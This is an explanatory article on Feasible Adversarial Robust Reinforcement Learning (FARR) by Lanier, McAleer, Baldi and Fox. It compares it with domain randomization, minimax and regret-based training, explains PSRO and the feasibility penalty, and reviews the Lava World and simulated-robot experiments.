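# Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR): Lanier, McAleer, Baldi and Fox on training against only the conditions an agent could handle

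## Why robust training needs limits on the adversary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number scoring the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. The agent's return is its total reward over one episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps in by γᵗ, where γ is 1 or slightly less. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the average return.

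For robots, much of that trial and error happens in a simulator, because practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But a simulator never matches the world exactly. Friction, masses and layouts differ somewhat, and a policy can rely on details that won't be there later. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a walking robot that trains on carpet and then has to walk on ice. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift.

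Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR) trains agents for conditions that nobody can specify in advance. JB Lanier, Pierre Baldi and Roy Fox of the University of California, Irvine, wrote *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) with Stephen McAleer, then at Carnegie Mellon University. McAleer is now at Anthropic according to the heading of his profile at MATS, a research-training programme, but the biography below it still lists him at OpenAI. The paper appeared on arXiv in July 2022 and as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference.

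### Three objectives for unknown conditions

Let θ be one setting of the conditions, such as the friction of a robot arm or the layout of a room. The agent does not see θ, though it may learn something about it by acting. The uncertainty set Θ contains every setting that training may use. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "underspecified environment" for an environment whose parameters the developer leaves open. The developer decides what can vary but does not have to specify how often each setting will occur. The task may be impossible under some θ in Θ.

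Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π under θ:

$$U(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The simplest way to train is domain randomization. The simulator draws θ at random for each episode, usually uniformly, and the policy learns to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\Theta)}\big[U(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

This has worked well in many transfers from simulation to hardware, but a high average score can hide a dangerous failure. A policy that scores 100 per cent on ninety-nine settings and zero on the hundredth still averages 99 per cent, even if failing on the hundredth injures somebody. Random draws also rarely produce structured environments. Dennis and colleagues point out that blocks placed at random on a grid almost never form the walls of a maze, so an agent trained this way is unprepared for one.

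The minimax objective looks at the worst case instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ U(\pi,\theta)$$

Pinto and colleagues pursued it with two learners. The protagonist does the task, while the adversary pushes on the simulated robot's body and earns exactly what the protagonist loses. They take turns: one policy improves while the other stays fixed, then they swap. The reasoning behind the pushes is that many modelling errors behave like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, acts like a force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. The test was to train with standard masses and friction and then change both. For most combinations the adversarially trained policies earned clearly more than ordinary ones. (In their version the adversary acts at every time step; Lanier and colleagues let it choose one θ per episode.)

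Regret measures how far a policy falls short of what was achievable:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

Training then aims to minimize the policy's largest regret over Θ. If every policy does equally badly under some θ, the best achievable return equals the policy's own and the regret is zero, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by walling off the goal of a maze. Dennis and colleagues designed their algorithm, PAIRED, for this reason. Since the best achievable return is unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same environments and estimates regret as the gap between the two agents' returns.

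They also proved that, under two assumptions, minimising the largest regret picks a policy that succeeds under every θ where success is possible. The assumptions are that such a policy exists and that returns fall into two clusters, success and failure, with a gap between them wider than the spread inside either. Many tasks have no such clusters, though, and in those tasks a harder condition can produce less regret. If the best possible return is 100 and the protagonist gets 60, the regret is 40. If the best possible return under a harder condition is 20 and the protagonist gets 10, the regret is only 10, so the adversary will ignore that condition.

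Hiding θ makes this worse. The benchmark in the formula is a policy tuned to one θ, and an agent that cannot see θ may be unable to match it. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), crediting Beukman and colleagues, explain in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* that regret can therefore stay high on conditions where the agent already does as well as its observations allow. Training that selects conditions by regret alone then keeps returning to those conditions, and learning stalls.

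### Too narrow or too broad

Minimax training targets the hard cases, and its guarantee covers everything in Θ, but it is hard to decide what Θ should include. Lanier and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that learns in simulation to fetch and handle objects. Its developer can't say exactly which layouts, events and objects the robot will meet. If Θ is too narrow, it will leave out some ordinary arrangements, and the worst-case guarantee won't apply to them. With a broad Θ, the adversary will learn to put the item on a shelf the robot can't reach, or to block a critical hallway with traffic permanently. It will keep doing so because nothing lowers the protagonist's return more reliably.

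What the protagonist learns from this depends on the reward. If every policy scores the same under an impossible θ, there is nothing to learn. If the reward penalizes attempts, for example through energy use or failed grasps, the best response to an impossible task is not to try. A robot that learned this would stay still even in a warehouse where it could reach the shelves.

The paper's second example is the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent keeps a hinged pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. Here unknown forces also push the pole. The invented returns below show how the objectives can rank two policies differently.

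| Force on the pole | Best achievable return | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Hard | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomization selects A, whose average is about 33 against B's 32. Regret also selects A, whose largest shortfall is 25 against B's 30. Minimax ranks them equally because both have a worst case of zero. But someone who expects hard pushes in use, and knows the impossible ones won't occur, would want B. If the last row is removed from Θ, minimax selects B, whose worst case is then 25 against A's 5, so the problem was that row and not the worst-case objective.

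When there is only one force to limit, a person can rule out impossible settings by hand, raising the limit until training breaks down and then lowering it. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this. They are more concerned with simulators that have dozens of coefficients, layouts and events, where a setting may be impossible only in combination with three others, which a simple list of ranges can't capture.

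Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing the task. In their method, the size of the force available to the adversary governs how pessimistic training is, and nine years later researchers still set it by hand. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, give the adversary a maximum force of 0.005 in cart-pole and 1.0 in three locomotion tasks. They explain that they cap the force in highly sensitive environments to keep the protagonist's policy from collapsing completely. They also sampled 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker facing an unrestrained adversary. In many of these steps, the robot was low to the ground, tilted and barely moving, so they were of little use for learning to run. They address this by cutting the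 adversary's reward when the protagonist is already in danger, but this requires hand-set thresholds for torso height, speed and so on, which differ for each robot.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust methods, does much the same in its version of Pinto and colleagues' approach. It limits the adversary to 5 newtons against each of three simulated runners and 10 newtons in a maze. In a car-racing task, the adversary's strength is 5 with one learning algorithm and 2 with another, so the workable limit seems to depend on how the protagonist learns as well as on the physics.

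FARR leaves Θ broad and penalises the adversary for choosing any θ under which no policy could reach a specified return. Setting the limits therefore becomes part of a game, which takes some theory to solve.

### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, so if the protagonist's payoff is U, the adversary's is −U. In most such games, an opponent can exploit a fixed strategy. If the warehouse robot always searches the left aisle first, an adversary that knows this will put every item on the right. To be less predictable, a player can use a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over strategies from which it draws one at the start of each episode. Below, σₚ is the protagonist's mixed strategy, σ_θ is the adversary's, and U(σₚ, σ_θ) is the protagonist's average payoff over their draws.

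A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$U(\sigma_p,\sigma_\theta^*)\ \le\ U(\sigma_p^*,\sigma_\theta^*)\ \le\ U(\sigma_p^*,\sigma_\theta)\quad\text{for all }\sigma_p,\ \sigma_\theta$$

Robustness depends on the right-hand inequality, which guarantees that the protagonist's expected return is at least the middle number, however the adversary picks conditions from Θ. That number is the value of the game, which is the same at every equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The guarantee is strong when Θ holds only conditions worth preparing for. But if Θ includes an impossible θ, the value can be no higher than the best return under that θ, and the guarantee may be useless. Solving the game more accurately would then only find a useless equilibrium more reliably.

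### Policy Space Response Oracles

In small games a computer finds the equilibrium directly from the table of payoffs. A robot has far too many possible policies for anyone to write the table down. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) for games of this kind. The method works on a small part of the table and lets reinforcement learning decide what to add:

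1. Give each player a starting population of strategies. One random policy each is enough.
2. Play every pairing in simulation, average the results, and enter them in a payoff table.
3. Treat that table as a complete game and compute its equilibrium. For two players in a zero-sum game this is cheap.
4. For each player, hold the opponent's equilibrium mixture fixed and train a new policy against it. Each episode draws one opponent from the mixture. Because the opponent no longer changes, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the result approximates a best response, the strategy that does best against that mixture.
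5. Add the new policies to the populations, fill in the missing table entries, and go back to step 3. Stop when neither player can find an improvement or the computing budget runs out.

PSRO outputs the last equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players might start with only rock. The best response to rock is paper, so paper is added to the table. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the loop stops because no new strategy does better against that mixture. Two learners that each trained only against the other's latest version could cycle through the three moves forever, but PSRO avoids this by keeping old strategies in the table.

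The underlying idea is older than deep learning. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), including McAleer, traces it to the double oracle algorithm of McMahan and colleagues (2003), who treated robust planning against an opponent as a zero-sum game. According to the survey, in a game with finitely many strategies, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium as long as step 4 always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. In a large game, nobody can check this condition exactly. When training fails to find a better response, there may be none, or the training may have been too short.

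PSRO can also take a long time to converge. In rock-paper-scissors it had to add every strategy in the game, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the problem extends to larger games. For any rule that picks the mixture in step 3 from the small table alone, there are games of any size on which PSRO either never converges or has to add every strategy first. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 addresses how much computation this takes. Tang and colleagues (2025) developed a distributed version, and Zhang and colleagues proposed a rule that picks additions by how hard the enlarged population would be to exploit. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) try to reduce the amount of simulated play. *Code-Space Response Oracles*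 (2026) takes a different direction and uses large language models to write policies as code.

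## How FARR defines feasible conditions and penalises the rest

FARR sorts conditions by how well any policy could do under them. Take one θ and train a policy on it alone until no further improvement is possible. That policy is the best response to θ, written BR(θ), and its expected return is the most that any agent could achieve there. Lanier and colleagues call θ feasible if this return reaches a threshold λ, which the developer chooses. The feasible set contains every such θ:

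$$\mathcal{F}^{\lambda}=\{\theta\in\Theta : U(\mathrm{BR}(\theta),\theta)\ge\lambda\}$$

This definition does not depend on the agent in training, so a θ that defeats the current protagonist can still be feasible. A θ can also be infeasible without being strictly impossible. In the cart-pole table above, any λ above 0 and up to 30 removes the impossible force and keeps the hard one, but a λ of 50 would remove both.

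Lanier and colleagues describe two situations in which the feasible set is the right one to prepare for. In one, the developer knows a lower bound on what an agent could achieve in the real environment. If λ is at or below that bound, the real conditions are inside the feasible set and training can ignore any outside it. In the other, the developer doesn't care how the agent behaves when the task can't be done. For example, it may not matter where a warehouse robot drives if no path leads to its shelf.

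### From a constraint to a penalty

The game that FARR is meant to solve is the minimax game with the adversary confined to the feasible set:

$$\min_{\sigma_\theta}\ \max_{\sigma_p}\ U(\sigma_p,\sigma_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(\sigma_\theta)\subseteq\mathcal{F}^{\lambda}$$

Here supp(σ_θ), the support, is the set of conditions that the adversary's mixture gives a positive probability. The adversary looks for the mixture that leaves even the protagonist's best reply with the lowest average return, and every condition in the mixture must be feasible. (The minimum now comes before the maximum, the reverse of the earlier minimax formula. With finitely many strategies, the order makes no difference once both players can mix.)

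To enforce this constraint directly, somebody would have to know the feasible set before the game began. Checking a single θ takes a whole training run, and a simulator with twenty coefficients and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ settings. FARR therefore drops the constraint and changes the payoffs:

$$\min_{\sigma_\theta}\ \max_{\sigma_p}\ U^{\lambda}(\sigma_p,\sigma_\theta)$$

$$U^{\lambda}(\pi,\theta)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } U(\mathrm{BR}(\theta),\theta)<\lambda\\ U(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

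U^λ is the protagonist's payoff, and the adversary receives its negative. An adversary that picks an infeasible θ loses C, a large positive number, whatever the protagonist does. If it picks a feasible θ, the payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game. The developer only needs to check the conditions that the adversary proposes, so nobody has to map the feasible set in advance. Lanier and colleagues check each proposed condition by training a separate policy on it.

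An algorithm that keeps a list of candidate conditions, as PSRO does, could delete the infeasible ones. Lanier and colleagues prefer a penalty because it defines the objective independently of any particular algorithm, so other methods for zero-sum games could use it too.

The penalty formally adds C to the protagonist's payoff, but the amount is the same whatever the protagonist does, so it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Lanier and colleagues train the protagonist on the task's ordinary reward and apply the penalty only in the payoff table they use to compute the equilibrium. This would be a problem if the adversary mixed feasible and infeasible conditions, because the protagonist would then adapt partly to the infeasible ones. The proof below rules out such mixtures at equilibrium.

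### The bowl and the three cabinets

Lanier and colleagues illustrate the change with a small game. The adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle is harder, and the right is locked. The robot can't see where the bowl is and must decide whether to try to grab it, with a penalty if it fails. When the robot is deployed, the bowl will always be in the left or middle cabinet, so the robot should always try. The payoffs below are illustrative.

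| | Left | Middle | Locked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot doesn't try | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best achievable return | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the ordinary minimax objective, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet and the robot never tries. If the robot sometimes tried, the adversary would do best by always using the locked cabinet, and the robot would then do best by giving up. The robot therefore gives up in every equilibrium, even though trying would be better for both of the cabinets it will encounter in use.

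The paper sets λ to 1 and C to 500. The best achievable return with the locked cabinet is 0, which is below λ, so both entries in that column become 500. The adversary would lose 500 by using it, compared with at most 2 for either of the others, so it avoids the locked cabinet. Trying then earns the robot more than not trying wherever the bowl is, so the robot always tries. The adversary's best remaining choice is the middle cabinet, where the robot earns 1.

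The result depends on λ:

| λ | Feasible cabinets | Where the bowl goes | What the robot does | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | All three | Locked | Never tries | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Left and middle | Middle | Always tries | 1 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Left | Left | Always tries | 2, but only for the left cabinet |
| Above 2 | None | Anywhere | Anything | None |

At λ = 0 the locked cabinet counts as feasible, because a robot that does nothing there earns exactly 0. The penalty never applies, and the robot goes back to refusing to try. So λ has to be higher than the return for doing nothing. At λ = 2, however, the middle cabinet drops out of training. This does no harm in a game where "try" is a single action, but a real robot has to learn the movements and would have practised only the easy reach.

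### Why the equilibria match

Lanier and colleagues prove that the example generalises. Their Theorem 1 concerns a C larger than any return the protagonist could achieve under any condition. With such a C, every Nash equilibrium of the penalised game is also an equilibrium of the game in which the adversary may choose only feasible conditions. The proof is short:

1. Take any infeasible condition θ′ and any feasible condition θ.
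2. If the adversary plays θ′, it receives −C against every protagonist policy.
3. If it plays θ against a policy π, it receives −U(π, θ). This is more than −C, because C exceeds every achievable return.
4. So θ is better for the adversary than θ′ whatever the protagonist does. In game theory, θ′ is strictly dominated.
5. No equilibrium gives a strictly dominated choice any probability, since the adversary could move that probability to θ and gain.
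6. The adversary's equilibrium mixture therefore contains only feasible conditions. The payoffs for these are unchanged, so a pair of mixtures that neither player wants to leave in the penalised game is also stable in the restricted one.

Conversely, if an adversary cannot improve on its mixture in the restricted game, adding options that each penalise it by C will not give it a reason to switch.

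In the cabinet game, where no return exceeds 2, a C of 3 would work as well as 500, but a C of 0.5 would be too small. Against a robot that always tries, the adversary would lose 1 with the middle cabinet and only 0.5 with the locked one, so it would go back to choosing the locked one. In their experiments, Lanier and colleagues set C to 50 for a grid task where no return is above zero, and to a million for simulated robots.

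The theorem requires at least one feasible condition because Step 4 compares each infeasible choice with a feasible one. If no condition is feasible, as in the last row of the table above, every entry in the payoff table is C. Any pair of strategies is then an equilibrium, so the solution gives the protagonist no guidance.

It also needs exact best responses, which is a much harder requirement to meet. U^λ uses the highest return any policy could achieve under θ, but a developer only has the return of a policy trained for a limited time. If that policy learned badly, a feasible condition will look infeasible and drop out of training. This error is most likely under the hard conditions that robust training is meant to cover. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a classifier to recognise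 feasible conditions instead. They note that in a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a failed run may only mean that the policy was poor.

The opposite error is probably rarer but does more damage. A few lucky episodes can make an infeasible condition look feasible. The adversary searches for whatever hurts the protagonist most, so it is likely to settle on that condition. In the cabinet game, one wrong label on the locked cabinet is enough to bring back the refusal.

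Even with exact best responses, the theorem does not guarantee the protagonist a return of λ. Suppose the bowl is behind one of two doors, the robot can open only one, and finding the bowl gives a reward of 10. A specialist trained for either door always opens that door and gets 10, so both conditions are feasible at λ = 10. But the protagonist doesn't know where the bowl is, so the most it can guarantee is an average of 5, by choosing a door at random. The gap is smaller when the protagonist can learn about θ by acting. For example, a robot can sense how hard something is pushing it and adjust, and the policies in the paper can use everything the agent has observed so far in the episode. The guaranteed return can also exceed λ, as in the cabinet game with λ = 0.5, where the robot can guarantee a return of 1.

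### Choosing the threshold

Lanier and colleagues recommend FARR mainly for problems whose requirements suggest a value for λ. Ideally, λ would be the lowest average return an optimal agent would get in any of the conditions it will meet in use. Sometimes this number is known from the task, because completing it always earns at least a certain amount. Otherwise, the developer can estimate how difficult conditions will get, or decide the greatest difficulty at which robust performance matters.

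If none of this is possible, Lanier et al. suggest setting limits by hand when few parameters vary. When many vary, they argue that searching for a useful λ may be easier, because it is a single number. They don't test this, and all their experiments assume that λ follows from the task.

Tuning the single threshold λ is easier than choosing a separate limit for each coefficient. Five candidate limits for each of twenty coefficients make about 95 trillion combinations. The values of λ also have a natural order, since raising λ can only remove conditions. And the best achievable return under θ doesn't depend on λ, so a developer who has estimated it once can try another threshold without retraining the specialist agents used for the estimate.

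A single threshold λ can only separate conditions by their best achievable return, which may not be the distinction the developer needs. Suppose the best possible return is 30 when a warehouse robot carries a heavy but ordinary box, and 40 when the floor is flooded, which will never happen in this warehouse. Any λ that keeps the box also keeps the flood, whereas a limit on water depth would remove the flood. A developer could use both, with manual limits for conditions that won't occur and λ for those that no agent could handle, but this brings back some of the manual work.

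The training score is a poor guide for choosing λ. Raising λ takes options away from the adversary, so the protagonist's guaranteed return in training can only rise or stay the same. In the cabinet game, that return goes from 0 to 1 to 2 as λ does. A developer who picked the λ with the best training score would therefore train against only the easiest conditions. Choosing λ well takes evidence from outside the game, such as trials in the real environment. Without such evidence, having a single number to tune doesn't make tuning easier.

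### How the objective differs from regret

Both FARR and regret use the best achievable return, so they are easy to confuse. Write b(θ) for that return. An adversary that maximises regret receives b(θ) − U(π, θ), while FARR's adversary receives

$$-U(\pi,\theta)\ \text{ if } b(\theta)\ge\lambda,\qquad -C\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Regret therefore rewards the adversary for choosing conditions in which a high return is achievable. FARR uses b(θ) only to decide whether a condition is feasible. Among feasible conditions, the adversary's reward depends only on the protagonist's return.

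Suppose the protagonist gets 1 out of a possible 2 on a hard task and 6 out of a possible 10 on an easy one. A regret-maximising adversary picks the easy task, where the shortfall is 4, compared with 1 on the hard task. FARR's adversary picks the hard task, where the protagonist earns less, as long as λ is no higher than 2. Lanier and colleagues consider regret useful for producing a broadly capable agent when the developer has no preference among tasks, but a developer who needs to maximise the lowest return would want the agent to practise on the hard task.

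In the cabinet game, regret doesn't rule out the locked cabinet, because a robot that tries there does worse than one that stays still. The robot's regret for trying is 1 with the locked cabinet. Its regret for not trying is 2 with the left cabinet and 1 with the middle one. If the robot had to commit to one policy, trying would minimise its largest regret. But the regret game in the paper allows mixed strategies, and with these payoffs the robot tries only two thirds of the time at equilibrium. The adversary uses the locked cabinet two thirds of the time and the left one otherwise, so it never uses the middle cabinet, which is the harder of the two that the robot will meet in use.

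These differences mostly disappear in tasks where the only outcomes are success and failure. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the protagonist's return U is its success rate. Suppose also that the best achievable return is always either 0 or 1, and that λ is 1. For a feasible task, regret is then 1 − U and the FARR adversary's payoff is −U. These differ by a constant, so both adversaries rank the feasible tasks in the same order. If both games could be solved exactly, the resulting protagonists would have the same guarantee over the feasible set.

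An infeasible task has a regret of 0, the same as a task the protagonist has mastered. A regret-maximising adversary therefore prefers solvable tasks that the protagonist still fails, but their advantage over infeasible tasks shrinks as the protagonist improves. At a success rate of 99 per cent, the advantage is only 0.01, which a small estimation error could hide. Under FARR, the adversary always receives −C for an infeasible task and −1 even for a mastered one, so the gap remains at least C − 1 however good the protagonist becomes.

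Estimation errors like these have led researchers to add an explicit feasibility rule to regret-based training as well. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that two common estimates of regret give low scores to unsolvable levels but also give high scores to levels that the agent already solves most of the time. Their own estimate finds harder levels, but it relies on a learned prediction of future reward, and an unsolvable level can get a high score if that prediction is too high. They therefore set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. This takes much less computation than training a specialist for every level, but a solvable level also scores zero until the agent first solves it.

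## How the game is solved and what the authors' experiments found

Lanier and colleagues solve the FARR game with a version of PSRO in which the adversary's strategies are conditions and the table holds FARR payoffs. One round goes like this:

1. Compute the equilibrium of the current table.
2. Train one new protagonist policy against the adversary's mixture.
3. Draw three new conditions uniformly at random from Θ.
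4. Train a separate policy, the evaluator, on each new condition, using the same learning algorithm, settings and budget as for the protagonist. If the evaluator's return is below λ, every payoff for that condition becomes C.
5. Simulate the other missing pairings, fill in the table and start again.

Step 1 uses fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951. Each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past choices, and in a zero-sum game these averages approach an equilibrium. Two thousand repetitions usually take a second or less.

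The adversary doesn't learn in this procedure. The equilibrium puts weight on the most damaging conditions drawn so far, but nothing steers the next draw towards harder ones. PSRO is still guaranteed to converge as long as new strategies keep arriving, but the guarantee doesn't cover tasks with continuous actions, such as the robot tasks described below. For those, Lanier and colleagues rely on their own and earlier experiments, in which PSRO reliably produced mixtures that were hard to exploit. Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how long convergence can take. If the hardest feasible conditions fill 5 per cent of Θ, ten rounds of three draws will find at least one of them about 79 per cent of the time. If they fill 1 per cent, the chance drops to 26 per cent. If a condition is only hard when each of twenty coefficients lies in the worse half of its range, about one draw in a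 million will qualify, so finding one will take some 350,000 rounds on average.

Lanier and colleagues name random search as a limitation. They say that applying FARR to simulators with many parameters would require efficient ways to find the adversary's best response and to estimate the best achievable return.

Each round takes four training runs, one for the protagonist and three for evaluators. On HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots in the experiments, a run lasts 7 million timesteps, so a round uses 28 million. Minimax training needs no evaluators and could use a quarter as many. Filling in the table takes fewer steps, at most 6 million for ten policies and thirty conditions, with 100 episodes of up to 200 steps per pairing. Each robot experiment took roughly 72 hours on a machine with 128 logical processor cores.

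### When an evaluator is wrong

The evaluators only approximate best responses, so they can label a feasible condition infeasible, or the reverse. Suppose λ is 1,000 and a perfect policy would earn 1,050 under some force. If the evaluator reaches only 950 in its 7 million timesteps, the algorithm gives that force the penalty. Later rounds don't correct the mistake because the algorithm only computes missing table entries.

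Noise can cause the opposite error. Suppose λ is 1,000, the best achievable return is 990, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 200. The average of 100 episodes then has a standard error of 20, so even a perfect evaluator will appear to reach 1,000 about 31 per cent of the time. With ten such conditions on the list, at least one will almost certainly pass, and the adversary can use it.

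Including a condition with a return of 990 does little harm, and an impossible condition with a return of 0 would have to be overestimated by fifty standard errors to be included. Noise of this size is therefore dangerous only when λ is close to the return on an impossible condition. A developer would want to set λ between the returns that count as failure and those that count as success, if the task has a gap between them.

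### Lava World

The first experiment has such a gap. Lava World is a 5×5 grid in which a small platform is surrounded by lava. The adversary picks a goal from the 24 cells other than the agent's starting cell, and the agent can't see which one it picked. The agent loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is in that cell. Otherwise the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps.

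The threshold is −10, so every goal on the platform is feasible and every goal in lava is infeasible. A specialist trained for a goal on the platform can walk straight to it and lose only a few points. If the goal is in lava, the best possible return is −15, from jumping in immediately, because staying on the platform until time runs out gives −20. The environment and the trained policies are deterministic, so one episode measures a policy's return exactly, although an evaluator can still fail to learn a good policy.

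The protagonist doesn't know which kind of goal it faces. The illustrative returns below assume that lava lies next to the starting cell and that searching the platform lowers the return by 4 on average when the goal is there.

| | Goal on the platform | Goal in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Jump into lava at once | −15 | −15 |
| Search the platform | −4 on average | −20 |

If a fraction p of the goals is in lava, searching earns −4(1 − p) − 20p, or −4 − 16p. This is worse than −15 once p exceeds 11/16, meaning at least 17 of the 24 possible goals are in lava. Searching first and jumping later doesn't help much, because after five unsuccessful steps a jump brings the total to −20, the same as waiting for the episode to end.

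Lanier and colleagues found this behaviour under two of the four objectives. The minimax adversary learned to put every goal in lava, and the protagonist learned to jump into it immediately. Domain randomization led to the same policy because most of the possible goals are in lava. An agent trained either way will jump into lava even when its goal is a couple of steps away on the platform.

The regret objective did better but still fell short of the best worst-case return over platform goals. Its adversary mostly chose platform goals, with some in lava. Lava goals remain useful to it because a protagonist that searches without finding the goal gets −20 when −15 was possible, a regret of 5. If the protagonist takes eight steps to reach a platform goal that a specialist reaches in four, its regret is only 4, although its return is about −8. The regret adversary therefore has less reason to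 choose distant platform goals than one that only minimizes the return.

FARR's protagonist had the best worst case of the four. With lava goals penalised, its adversary has to spread the goal over the platform. A fixed search route would be easy to exploit, since the adversary could always use the last cell on it. In this experiment each policy does follow a fixed route, because its network sees only the agent's current cell and always picks the same action there. The variety comes from PSRO, which draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode. (Domain randomization produces a single policy, so it would have had a predictable route even if it had learned to search.)

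Lanier and colleagues also tried the three game objectives with self-play instead of PSRO, training the protagonist, adversary and evaluator continuously against one another. Self-play with the regret objective is the original PAIRED algorithm. The learning method allowed randomised policies, but the policies were nearly deterministic for most of training. They cycled, and neither FARR nor PAIRED converged. The best worst-case average either reached over platform goals was −9. Under minimax, the protagonist settled on jumping into lava with both self-play and PSRO.

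So the penalty alone wasn't enough, even on a 25-cell grid. A developer who added it to an ordinary adversarial training loop could remove the impossible goals and still get a protagonist that keeps adapting to the adversary's latest choice of goal.

Lava World doesn't test the random search, though. With three new goals a round, eight rounds are enough to try all 24.

### Three robots under random forces

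The other experiments use robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Hopper is a single hopping leg, and Walker2D is a pair of walking legs. All three move in a vertical plane and earn reward mainly for going forward. A horizontal force between −100 and 100 pushes on the robot's torso at every timestep. An episode lasts at most 200 timesteps.

The adversary doesn't choose each push. At the start of an episode it sets two numbers, α and β, each above 0 and at most 10, and these fix the probability distribution from which the simulator draws the pushes. The distribution is a beta distribution, which produces a number X between 0 and 1, and the force is

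$$F=200X-100,\qquad X\sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

The average force is 100(α − β)/(α + β), so unequal values push the robot in one direction. Two settings with the same average can still feel very different:

| α | β | Average force | Pushes during an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Mostly mild, in both directions |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Any strength equally likely |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Nearly always full strength, in a random direction |
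| 10 | 1 | 82 | Strong, and nearly always in the same direction |

The protagonist never observes α or β, but its network has memory, so it can in principle infer the kind of episode from the first pushes and adjust its gait. Some settings make it practically impossible to earn reward.

Lanier and colleagues tested three thresholds on each robot: −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for both Hopper and Walker2D. HalfCheetah can have negative returns because it loses reward when it moves backwards. A return of 1,000 averages 5 per timestep over a full episode.

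To score the results, Lanier and colleagues first had to determine which forces were feasible. They trained specialists on all 121 combinations of 11 α values and 11 β values, using seven random seeds for each. A setting counted as feasible if the specialists' average return across the seeds reached λ. They then ran each trained protagonist for 100 episodes on every feasible setting and reported its lowest average return, the feasible worst-case return.

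Mapping the settings this way took 847 training runs per robot. At 7 million timesteps each, HalfCheetah's map would take about 5.9 billion timesteps, as many as 210 rounds of FARR. The map was only for scoring, and a developer using FARR wouldn't make one. But most of the runs came from repeating each setting seven times. One evaluator per setting would take 121 runs, and FARR trains that many evaluators in about forty rounds. With two parameters, FARR may save little training compared with checking a coarse grid in advance. It would save much more with twenty parameters, where random draws are also least likely to find the hard conditions.

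FARR did well at all three thresholds on all three robots, although the feasible region changed considerably between them. Minimax consistently failed because its adversary chose forces that no policy could overcome, so the protagonist had nothing to learn from. FARR's adversary could use only forces under which an evaluator had reached the threshold λ, and it gave most weight to those that hurt the protagonist most.

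Domain randomization and regret do not use λ, so they train on the same conditions whatever threshold the developer chooses. Domain randomization draws α and β uniformly, which gives an average push stronger than 50 in one direction about a third of the time. In most of the tests, Lanier and colleagues found at least one feasible force under which the protagonists trained with these two objectives did badly.

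The exceptions were at the highest threshold for each robot. On Hopper with λ at 600, domain randomization and regret also did well, as did regret on HalfCheetah with λ at 1,000. At these thresholds, the test covers only the forces under which high returns are possible, which are also where a regret-maximising adversary has most to gain. A developer who only cares about such conditions may not need FARR.

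### What the comparison leaves out

Lanier and colleagues solved minimax, regret and FARR with the same version of PSRO and the same learning algorithm for the protagonist. This is a good way to compare objectives, because differences in results are unlikely to come from one method having a better solver. But it doesn't compare FARR with the other methods as people normally run them. Pinto and colleagues alternate between training two learners, and PAIRED trains an adversary to generate environments. Only the self-play test in Lava World comes close to that comparison, and FARR also failed to converge there.

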